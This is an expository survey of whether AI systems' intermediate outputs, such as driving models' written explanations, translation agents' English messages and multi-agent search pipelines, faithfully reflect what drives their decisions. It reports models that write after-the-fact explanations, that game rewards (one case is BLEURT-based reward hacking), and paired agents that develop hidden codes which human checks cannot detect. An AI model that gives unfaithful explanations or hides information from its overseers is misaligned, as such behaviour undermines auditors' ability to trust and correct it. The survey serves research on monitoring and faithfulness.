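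In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the camera images for regions that reproduce the plan when everything else is hidden and change it when only those regions are hidden. In UniAD and two other networks, plans that depended on small or unevenly spread regions were more likely to overlap a recorded obstacle. Three measures of this concentration separated colliding from safe plans with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number and layout of visible objects scored between 0.55 and 0.64. This kind of warning doesn't need bounding boxes, but it doesn't explain how the planner interpreted the regions it identifies.

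Other researchers try to name the planner's internal features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the planner's internal numbers as a few active features at a time, and looking at the scenes that activate each feature. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) did this for GTRS, a planner that rates candidate paths for collisions, traffic-light compliance and other criteria. A feature for "car ahead" influenced the traffic-light rating, probably because cars often queue at lights. The rating is readable and the planner uses it, but it depends partly on the car ahead, much like the red-light signal that also turned on for pedestrians. Switching off three features that seemed harmful raised the overall driving score from 0.50 to 0.59 (the unmodified planner scored 0.52), but the car made less progress.

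In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that produces no boxes or maps. They edited camera images, for example by changing a traffic light, and found features that responded consistently. Strengthening single features by hand changed the planned steering or braking predictably. These features pass the intervention test that PARA-Drive's boxes fail, because the planner computes its path from them. Their names are less reliable than a box's, because researchers assign them after training, from the examples they happen to inspect. A box's meaning is stated before training and can be checked against human labels.

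## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Some newer vision-language driving models take in camera images, write one or more sentences about the scene and the right manoeuvre, and then output a path. A sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" describes the road, and a person can check that description against labels. The sentence also implies that the car slows because of the pedestrian, and testing that requires an intervention.

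### How Alpamayo-R1 learns text and path together

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind. A language model that also accepts images receives the camera views and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and predicts the next six seconds of driving. For training, the engineers convert each path into 128 extra tokens, an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments, so that text and path form one sequence. If $o$ is the input, $r$ the explanation and $a$ the path, the loss is

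$$-\log p(r, a \mid o) = -\log p(r \mid o) - \log p(a \mid r, o)$$

The first term is an auxiliary loss that trains the model's explanation to match a reference text. The second trains the model to predict the path from both the explanation and the input. The model can therefore lower the second term by using only the images and motion in the input, bypassing the explanation.

The reference texts cover 700,000 video clips. Each text states a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and includes only causes that were visible in the two seconds before the decision. People verified about a tenth of the texts, and language models such as GPT-5 generated the rest.

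In the car, a separate decoder produces the path from the language model's activations for the images, the motion and the explanation. The decoder's training loss cannot change the language model, so it cannot make the explanation drift. But the decoder can still bypass the explanation by relying on the activations for the images and the motion.

A later stage uses reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is a grade from a large reasoning model, which compares the explanation with the reference text. The second scores the path for safety, comfort and closeness to human driving. The third, the consistency reward, checks whether the text and path agree. A program translates the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 if speed and steering both match. It gives 0 if either differs or if it cannot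 parse the text. The table shows the effect on a small version of the model.

| Training | Path error | Explanation grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Consistency reward added | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Safety reward added | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

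Rewarding good explanations alone made them agree with the path less often. The consistency reward more than reversed this drop, but it compares the text only with the path, not with the reasons the model chose it. A model that slows for a red light and writes "slow down for the pedestrian" gets the full consistency reward. It can also get the reward by adjusting the text to fit a path it would have driven anyway. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that text and path may both come from shared visual features, which would make the text an after-the-fact explanation.

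Learning to explain seems to improve driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the model that learned to explain had a path error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on paths alone, and in simulation it left the road in 11% of scenarios instead of 17%. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance, and "faithful" only if it reflects how the model chose its action. The perception heads in PARA-Drive were functional in a similar sense, since they improved the planner during training and had no effect on it afterwards.

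### What a reward for the path leaves unsupervised

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoDrive-P3, a model that writes its perception, its predictions and its plan in turn. The perception part contains boxes around the important objects, and the prediction part labels what each object will do. They argue that earlier systems rewarded only the plan and so left the other two parts without direct supervision.

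The training method makes the problem concrete. The model samples a group of answers to the same scene, and answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

When an answer has a positive advantage, training makes the whole answer more likely. Suppose two answers contain the same good path, but one draws a correct box around a cyclist and the other omits the cyclist. If the reward depends only on the path, both answers have the same advantage, so training reinforces the omission as strongly as the correct box.

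Ye and colleagues added rewards for perception and prediction, each weighted 40% as heavily as the planning reward. The perception reward multiplies the average overlap between predicted and true boxes by the mean of precision and recall. On nuScenes, the perception score rose from 0.33 after imitation training to 0.64, and the prediction score rose from 0.23 to 0.54. The collision rate fell from 0.17% to 0.06%, compared with 0.12% when only the plan was rewarded.

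The published results omit the perception and prediction scores of the model rewarded only for planning, so they don't show whether its boxes became less accurate. The researchers also didn't edit the boxes to see whether the path changed, so the extra rewards may instead have improved features that the planner uses directly. A "fast" version that writes the boxes, labels and path but no reasoning had a collision rate of 0.08%, so the reasoning text added little.

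Foutter and colleagues published the kind of measurement missing here. They trained one driving model with several different rewards and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge its answers on about 20,000 German driving scenes. Gemini checked five links, including whether the description matched the images and the justification matched the path.

| Training | Path error | Description fits scene | Justification fits path | All five links hold |
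|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Path reward plus consistency critic | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Rewarding only the path did not cause semantic drift in this experiment. The descriptions became slightly more accurate, but almost half still didn't fit the scene.

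The critic in the last row, called Pinocchio, is a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's judgements. Since Gemini also scored the results, some of the improvement may reflect quirks in Gemini's judgements. But in a human check, Gemini agreed with the majority of annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

Other results suggest that driving training can make a model's written answers less accurate. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The four driving models they tested were 2 to 34 percentage points less accurate than the general models they were built on. Two of the four shared a base model, but one lost 2 points and the other lost 11. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards, because the first was graded on whether its answers were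 correct, while the second was rewarded for tying its reasoning to recorded paths. Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, had the largest loss, falling from 70.6% to 36.9%, which is below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. The benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of this loss may be due to formatting.

### Changing the text and measuring the path

Foutter and colleagues show formally that a faithful model must be consistent, but a consistent model may still compute its path by another route.

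In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) looked for such a route by training versions of a driving model with some of the information removed. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving recordings, and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning. After training, they also changed the model's text or images. Both scores below are out of 100. The open-loop score compares the plan with recorded driving, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulator in which the car follows the plan.

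| Version | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, writes reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Writes reasoning, no motion or route data | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| First version, contradictory decision inserted in its text | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| First version, images from a contradictory scene | 92.4 | 92.3 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the plan comes mainly from the car's own motion and route. The evidence about motion is strong, but the evidence about text is weaker. A model without images scores 92.9 on the test, so the test can hardly detect the effect of a sentence, and a path can change without changing its score.

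In another, more direct test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement and left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction, but the path went the other way.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited a model's written text, kept the images and motion fixed, and recomputed the path to measure how far it moved. Any new wording can shift a path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives average changes in metres, with the full effect of blanking the cameras for scale.

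| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than what the text meant. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words, which may explain why an instruction to do the opposite had no measurable effect.

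Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its explanation barely moved the path, but a contradictory explanation moved it by 0.64 metres, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The explanation is apparently redundant when it agrees with the images, so a test that only deletes text would have missed its influence. That 19% is not obviously small, because blanking the cameras removes the whole scene while the edit changes one decision, though Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between explanation and path weak.

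The Alpamayo-R1 model that Manalu and colleagues tested had only imitation training. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning, and its path responded to all three kinds of contradictory text. This fits the idea that a consistency reward can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasons and its path, although the experiment does not isolate that reward's effect. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory explanations did not change the path of Alpamayo-1.5, but they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events.

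These distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction that the new text described. For unedited text, Manalu and colleagues compared the direction stated in the text with the side where the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, neither better than chance.

The low figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. Alpamayo's explanations often describe a "nudge" around an obstacle, and NVIDIA's definition of an out-of-lane nudge includes returning to the original lane. A car that nudged left as stated could therefore finish slightly to the right. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path even though rewriting the decision had little effect, so passing a consistency check does not show that the text determines the path.

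Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add hazards, such as a roadway fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They then checked whether the model's text and path both responded suitably to the hazard and did so for the same reason. Their model met both conditions in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three). That difference is too small to show that training for consistency makes a car safer.

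The path and text of Foutter and colleagues' model were scored separately. The path responded suitably to 31.8% of the hazards, and the text to 18.2%. In about a quarter of the scenes, the path responded without a matching explanation, so an investigator reading the text would not have learned why the car reacted.

### A rule that checks paths against stated facts

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) moved the text outside the planner. They took an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, and froze it. It proposes 32 paths, scores them and drives the best one. A separate vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the present scene:

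- the colour of the traffic light and the distance to its stop line
- the gap to the vehicle ahead
- the free width on each side and the adjacent lanes, including any with oncoming traffic
- the positions and speeds of other road users
- the free distance to the first required stop

The model learned these facts from maps and annotations, with no reward for driving, so the planner could not make the sheet depart from its stated meaning, much as in the independently trained concept bottlenecks. The facts can still be wrong. The table gives the errors on 1,600 held-out scenes, half real and half rendered by a simulator.

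| Fact | Real images | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights found | 65% | 89% |
| Reported red lights that were correct | 77% | 87% |
| Vehicles ahead found | 86% | 92% |
| Free distance within 2 metres | 72% | 79% |
| Required stops reported as clear road | 20% | 11% |

The sheet missed about a third of red lights on real images and described one required stop in five as clear road.

Jain and colleagues compared two ways of using the sheet. In one, a learned component received the facts as input. This component was either a re-ranker, which scores the planner's paths again, or a retrained version of the planner's final layers. In the other, a fixed rule removed every path that conflicted with a stated fact. A path had to stay within the free width, keep at least half a metre from other road users, avoid oncoming lanes, stop before a red light and run no more than 3 metres past the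 free distance.

Suppose the sheet lists a red light with a stop line 18 metres ahead, and the planner's top-ranked path covers 30 metres. The rule removes that path and records the red light as the cause. The car then takes the highest-ranked path that conflicts with none of the listed facts. If no such path remains, it keeps the original one.

The test used navhard, a set of difficult scenes and simulated continuations. Scores are out of 100, with 95% intervals in brackets. The matched control replaces the path in the same frames with the planner's next choice, without using a fact.

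| Use of the facts | Score | Change from the same set-up without facts | Margin over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, frozen planner | 41.2 | – | – |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rule, exact facts | 45.6 | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Re-ranker, model's facts | 35.5 | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) | – |
| Retrained layers, model's facts | 39.4 | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) | – |

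Neither learned component showed a detectable benefit. The re-ranker did use the sheet, since removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames. However, its chosen path agreed with the whole sheet in only about half of frames. Both components scored below the unmodified planner even without the facts, so a better design might make better use of them.

The rule improved on the planner alone by 2.4 points, but the uncertainty interval for its 2.0-point margin over the matched control includes zero. Part of the gain may therefore come from abandoning the planner's first choice in the frames the rule changed. The control is demanding because the facts also determined which frames it changed, so it shares any benefit from picking the right frames. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin over the control is 3.6 points and clearly above zero, so correct facts can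 help.

It is less clear that more accurate facts from the model would help. Another round of training on the model's most common errors made its facts more accurate, but the rule's gain fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues also built a stronger system that scored 51.8 without using any facts. Using the stated free distance to limit how far this system travels raised its score by 0.3 points on navhard, which is within noise, and lowered it by 2.0 points on a broader test. The limit helped in scenes where the original planner failed, but distances taken from other scenes helped about as much there, so the benefit may have come from stopping earlier.

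Better driving therefore remains unproven, but every intervention by the rule has a stated cause. An auditor can look up the fact that removed a path, compare it with the road, enter the correct value and run the rule again. Auditors can check much less in the learned components, or in a planner that can bypass its boxes through latent features.

The stated cause can still be wrong. The rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and in 40% of them the removed path failed the simulator safety test that corresponds to the stated reason. Some of the remaining reasons may have been true but too cautious, since the rule's margins don't exactly match the simulator's tests.

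The record also covers only the rule's interventions, not why the frozen planner proposed a path or chose it over another. If the sheet misses a red light, the rule doesn't intervene and the planner's path stays unchanged. The same happens with any hazard that the sheet has no entry for.

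## Translation through English by two jointly trained agents

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured what joint training does to English when it is the interface between two networks, or agents. The first agent translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the English may undergo language drift, in which words or grammar depart from ordinary human use. Translations are easier to score than a driving model's written explanations, because people can write down beforehand what each sentence should say, whereas a scene has many correct descriptions.

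*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017) had already reported the same problem in agents that negotiated in English over how to split books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then trained to earn points. Updating both agents in the second stage "led to divergence from human language", so the researchers froze one and gave the other an update on human dialogues after every four updates on the reward.

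With these precautions, the learner's average score against its frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Its perplexity on human messages, which is lower when a model predicts them better, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this increase could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a negotiation has no correct next message.

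### How the translation game works

Lee and colleagues first trained each agent separately on translated TED talks. Joint training then used Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in French, English and German. The first agent reads a French caption $F$ and writes an English message $E$. The reward is the log-probability that the second agent gives to the human German caption $G$:

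$$R = \log p_B(G \mid E)$$

If one message gives the German caption a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.01, the reward rises from −6.9 to −4.6. The second agent learns by ordinary backpropagation to make the German caption more probable. The first learns by REINFORCE, which for each word $e_t$ of the message follows the gradient of

$$(R - b_t)\,\log p_A(e_t \mid e_{<t}, F)$$

where $e_{<t}$ stands for the words written so far and the baseline $b_t$ is a prediction of the reward at that point. A further term encourages the agent to try varied words. Meanwhile, the second agent keeps adapting to whatever the first one writes.

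The human English captions played no part in these updates. Lee and colleagues used them only to score the messages, which made the drift measurable. The score is BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the human version. If $p_n$ is the matching fraction of $n$-word runs over the whole test set,

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

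where $B$ drops below 1 when the translations are too short. For a photo that a person had captioned "a child sitting on a rock formation", one jointly trained agent wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Four of its eight words match, as do two of its seven word pairs and none of the longer runs.

BLEU also penalises correct rewording, so even good translations score well below 100. A single score is therefore a poor measure of quality, but a large fall on the same captions suggests that the English has changed. Very long messages would also lower the score, and the first agent tended to repeat words without stopping, so the researchers capped each message at the length of its French source.

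### What happened to the English

The table gives BLEU scores on the captions. Scores for joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Joint training | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Joint, with image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Joint, with language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
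| Joint, with both | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| One network, French straight to German | – | 30.73 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8 points but cut the English score by more than half. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The German output still described an older man, though in a black shirt instead of a jacket. The second agent had apparently learned to treat "teaching" as "man".

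Freezing the first agent left the English unchanged. Training only the second agent still produced about three quarters of the German improvement, so much of the gain didn't require changing the interface. The German score was 2 points lower than with plain joint training, and over 5 points lower than with the best constrained system in the table.

The constraints are two extra rewards for the first agent. One is the probability that a language model, trained on ordinary English, gives to the message. The other comes from a network that matches captions with photographs, and is higher when the message fits the right photo. With both terms,

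$$R = \log p_B(G \mid E) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(E) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{photo} \mid E)$$

where the two $\beta$ values set the weights. These terms work much like an auxiliary loss, although neither compares the message with a human translation.

Compared with plain joint training, the constraints more than doubled the English score and raised the German one, so better German didn't require the English to drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrow the range of languages the agents have to search. This is plausible, because REINFORCE has to find good messages by sampling from a vocabulary of about 20,000 word pieces. Another possibility is that the first agent learned how captions are usually written from the language model in the table, which was trained on photo captions. But with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles and no photo term, German still reached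 26.88, so most of its improvement didn't depend on captions, although English reached only 21.63.

### Why fluent English is not enough

The language-model reward depends only on the message, so it doesn't measure whether the message matches the French. In Lee and colleagues' example, two agents could use the fluent sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The relabelling argument from the first section still applies. If the first agent swaps the meanings of two equally probable sentences and the second agent learns the swap, neither the German nor the language-model reward changes. The photo reward does change, because it compares the message with the scene.

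The agent that wrote "punk" for the child on the rock used that word in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". The German correctly had "Kind". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" to children, so the two agents must have developed this meaning during joint training. Lee and colleagues found such swaps under plain joint training, fewer when the language model was the only constraint, and none with both constraints.

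Messages trained with the language model alone were slightly more fluent than those trained with both constraints, but further from the human English. They often contained stray quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models. In the jacket example, both the message and the German translation lost the word "black".

The photo reward added a modest 1 to 2 points to the English score with each of four language models, but scores often varied by more than 1 point between runs. All four differences passed a statistical test, but the test used one run per method and so ignored that variation. The photo reward also did little by itself, giving a score of 14.20.

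The photo-matching network also had unusually good training data. It was trained on Flickr30k, the source of Multi30k's pictures and English captions. Few other interfaces come with so many human descriptions of the things their messages refer to. Even with such data, photographs can't establish what a message about a cause, a plan or a past event means.

### Three kinds of language drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two clip-art scenes and a listener has to pick it out. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

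- Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker trained on the reward wrote "it is camping camping". A language model's probability for the message measures this.
- Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and the scene. Another speaker used "tree" for the ground. The measures are a captioning model's probability for the message given the picture, and overlap with human captions.
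- Pragmatic drift is a difference between what the listener infers from a message and what a person would infer. Its measure is the gap between the speaker's success with its trained listener and its success with people.

Some of the negotiation agents showed something like pragmatic drift. They opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur alone by letting the speaker choose only from the captions, up to five, that people had written for the target scene. Every message was therefore fluent and true, which ruled out the other two kinds of drift. The table shows how often the listener picked the right scene as more of the two agents was trained on the reward.

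| Vision networks trained on the reward | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88% | 92% |
| Speaker's | 92% | 90% |
| Both | 96% | 88% |

In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess between them. The trained listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the message had come to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even a darker picture. Such a code is possible because choosing one of five captions can convey up to 2.3 bits, and the listener needs only one bit to choose between two scenes.

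This is leakage, in the terms used for concept bottlenecks. The evidence that the agents improved together is strong, but the fall in human success is less certain. If each figure for human success is based on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, a drop of 4 points is only about two standard errors.

A comparison with human labels can't detect this code, because each message is a human label. The English scores in the translation game can't detect such a code either, since two agents could use the choice between "a man" and "a guy" to pass on some other detail, and both versions would be good English. One test would be to give the messages to another German translator, trained on human English captions and never on these agents' messages. If its German is clearly worse than the second agent's, the messages probably contain something that ordinary English doesn't express.

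Lazaridou and colleagues' best remedy was to freeze a captioning model and use the reward only to choose among 20 sentences the model proposed. People then found the right scene 86% of the time, compared with 78% with the ordinary captioning model and 62% with one fine-tuned directly on the reward. This works only if the frozen model proposes a suitable sentence.

### Learning from a briefly trained teacher

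Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with a remedy that needs neither photographs nor a separate language model. It borrows an idea from research on how human languages evolve. When each generation learns from a limited number of the previous generation's sentences, regular patterns tend to survive and oddities tend to disappear. The method starts with the two pretrained agents, called students, and repeats four steps:

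1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers jointly on the German for 4,000 updates. Their English may start to drift.
3. Let the first teacher translate French captions, and train the first student to imitate its English for only 200 updates.
4. Freeze the first student and train the second student for 300 updates to turn its English into German.

The short imitation stage is meant to pass on useful changes but not the teacher's quirks. Lu and colleagues used straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE for the joint updates.

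In the reported results, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score steady. The next table shows each method at its best German score, where ordinary joint training had lost more than 10.2 English points. The last column shows how often a photo-matching network found the right picture among 20 from the English alone (chance is 5%).

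| Training | English | German | Right photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
| First agent frozen | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Joint training | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Joint, message length capped | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Joint, plus human translations | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

These results confirm the main pattern that Lee and colleagues found, but the amount of drift differs. With a length cap, the English score fell by 6 points here and by 15 in the earlier experiment. Lu and colleagues used a different gradient method and a learning rate that started a hundred times lower, so the size of the drift seems to depend heavily on how the agents are trained.

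Imitation did remove some drift. After most imitation stages, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving. This happened whether they stopped after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates, so the earlier imitation had not stopped joint training from causing drift.

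Keeping the English score steady is a limited success, because the English was poor to begin with. For a sentence about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the original agent wrote "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Twenty-two people who could see the French compared the English messages. They preferred seeded iterated learning to ordinary joint training 88% of the time. They preferred it to the original agent 60% of the time, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

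The row "plus human translations" is supervised self-play, which keeps training the agents on their original human-translated sentences during joint training. It looks almost as good in the table. But *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that the agents' English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 updates. At the same point, the gradients for better German and for human-like English began to point in opposite directions. Giving the human translations more weight only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. An auditor who approved the English shortly before the collapse would have had no warning, so an interface needs to be tested again after any further joint training.

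Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents became worse at predicting human translations. The supervised variant adds the human translations to step 2, when the teachers train on the German. It also avoided the collapse, and it ended with the highest English score of the methods compared. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though not as well as supervised self-play.

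### Larger translation models

The agents in the translation game were small recurrent networks, with one layer of 256 units for reading and another for writing. The captions were about a dozen words long and described visible scenes. Larger models start with better English, which may slow drift, but they could also learn subtler codes. Drift therefore needs to be measured separately in the teams of language models that researchers now train on a shared reward.

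Attia and Fikri (2026) ran the closest recent experiment, in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a single network for both translations, so it is not a replication. Each network, a dedicated translation model with 600 million or 1.3 billion parameters, translated English into another language and back. The reward measured only how closely the recovered English matched the original. The intermediate translation is the interface, and it could be scored against human references.

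The interface improved in all six languages tested. On chrF++, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and words, the smaller model's score rose from 48.80 to 52.79 for Russian and from 24.38 to 28.13 for Central Aymara. Separate language models also judged the translations more fluent in five of the six.

Several features of the design may have prevented drift. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. Attia and Fikri refreshed that copy every 16 steps, however, so the penalty probably limited how fast the model changed more than how much it changed overall. Because one network did both translations, learning to read a language better could also help it write that language. Attia and Fikri also describe the training as acting on the translation back into English. If so, the first translation received no direct reward for being easy to decode. The experiment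 didn't vary these features separately, so it doesn't show which mattered.

The choice of reward mattered. When Attia and Fikri replaced the overlap score with BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge translations, the model learned to score well on its recovered English while the quality of its Central Aymara translations collapsed. Training would have seemed to be going well from the reward alone, but comparing the Aymara translations with human references revealed the failure.

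## Teams of language models trained on a shared reward

Many systems now answer questions by splitting the work into jobs for language models, such as rewriting the question for a search engine, choosing useful documents, planning, criticising a draft and writing the final answer. Sometimes each job has its own model, and sometimes one model does every job under different instructions. The messages passed between jobs are text, so a person can read each step. Training the whole team on the quality of the final answer could change what those messages mean, as it did in the translation game.

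### A question rewriter with a frozen partner

The two agents in that game adapted to each other, but text can depart from ordinary English even when only the writer learns. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, placed a question rewriter in front of a frozen question-answering system. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with the small words removed. The rewriter first learned to paraphrase, and then trained by REINFORCE with a reward equal to the $F_1$ score for the words the system's answer shared with the correct one.

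| Question sent to the system | Answer score | Average length | Paraphrase quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 | 9.6 words | – |
| Rewriter before the reward | 31.0 | 6.3 words | 11.4 |
| Rewriter after the reward | 36.8 | 11.9 words | 8.6 |

The answers improved, but the rewriter got worse at ordinary paraphrasing, as measured on photo captions. In a companion paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) found that 99.8% of the trained rewriter's questions began with "What is name". One clue described the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. Before training on the reward, the rewriter turned it into "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Repeating informative words is an old way to give them more weight in a search.

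The second question is worse English but arguably closer to the clue, because the first leaves out Gandhi and asks who influenced the count. Here the loss of fluency did not mean a loss of content, and ranking the two questions by fluency alone would put them in the wrong order.

Because the answering system was frozen, the pair could not develop new meanings for words, and the rewriter could only exploit how the system already responded. Buck and colleagues warn that a rewriter can still learn to send the same meaningless question every time and earn some reward, since the system can often guess a likely answer from the documents. They added a term that rewards varied wording, which usually prevented this.

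### One answer score for a whole search pipeline

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes MMOA-RAG, in which one model with 8 billion parameters is trained on three jobs together, with a different prompt for each: rewriter, selector and generator. The rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, and a fixed search model retrieves ten Wikipedia passages. The selector lists the numbers of the helpful passages, and the generator answers from those.

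The reward isn't divided at all. Every job receives the full score of the final answer, with two adjustments. If job $i$ sees the input $o_i$ and writes the message $m_i$, its reward is

$$R_i = F_1 + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi(m_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_0(m_i \mid o_i)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before joint training. The penalty $P_i$ enforces format. It is −0.5 for more than four sub-questions or an overlong answer, and −1 for a list of passages that repeats a number or breaks the required format. The last term charges the model for leaving its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a message that has become ten times as probable as it was under the frozen copy costs 0.23, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1.

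Neither adjustment checks whether a message is true. The selector can write only passage numbers, commas and the word "Document", so its format can hardly drift, but the claim that a listed passage is helpful could become false without any penalty. The answer score is also a noisy measure of whether a passage is helpful. Without any passages, the untrained model scored 31 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, so some answers will earn a reward whichever passages the selector lists.

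Joint training raised the answer score from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, and by 3.4 and 1.9 points on two other datasets. It also seems to have improved the messages in the example Chen and colleagues present. The task was to find the former name of the conference in which Vermont's soccer team plays. Before joint training, the selector listed eight passages, none of which contained the answer, and afterwards it listed only the passage that did.

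One reason may be that the selector had a poor starting point. Before joint training, it learned from labels that marked a passage as helpful if it shared any significant word with the question or the correct answer. By that rule, almost any passage about Vermont sports would qualify. An answer-based reward can improve on labels this crude, much as driving rewards slightly improved a car's descriptions of the road.

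In the same example, however, the new rewriter's second sub-question was "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". It does not mention Vermont or soccer, so a person who saw only that sub-question could not know which conference was meant. Four of the five passages it retrieved were about unrelated conferences or their tournaments, and the fifth happened to contain the answer.

The selector also became partly redundant. A version trained without a selector scored 47.9 on HotpotQA, 0.4 points below the full system. The researchers suggest that the generator learns during joint training to ignore unhelpful passages by itself. If so, the reward does little to keep the selector's list accurate, and an auditor can't assume that the answer relied on every passage in it.

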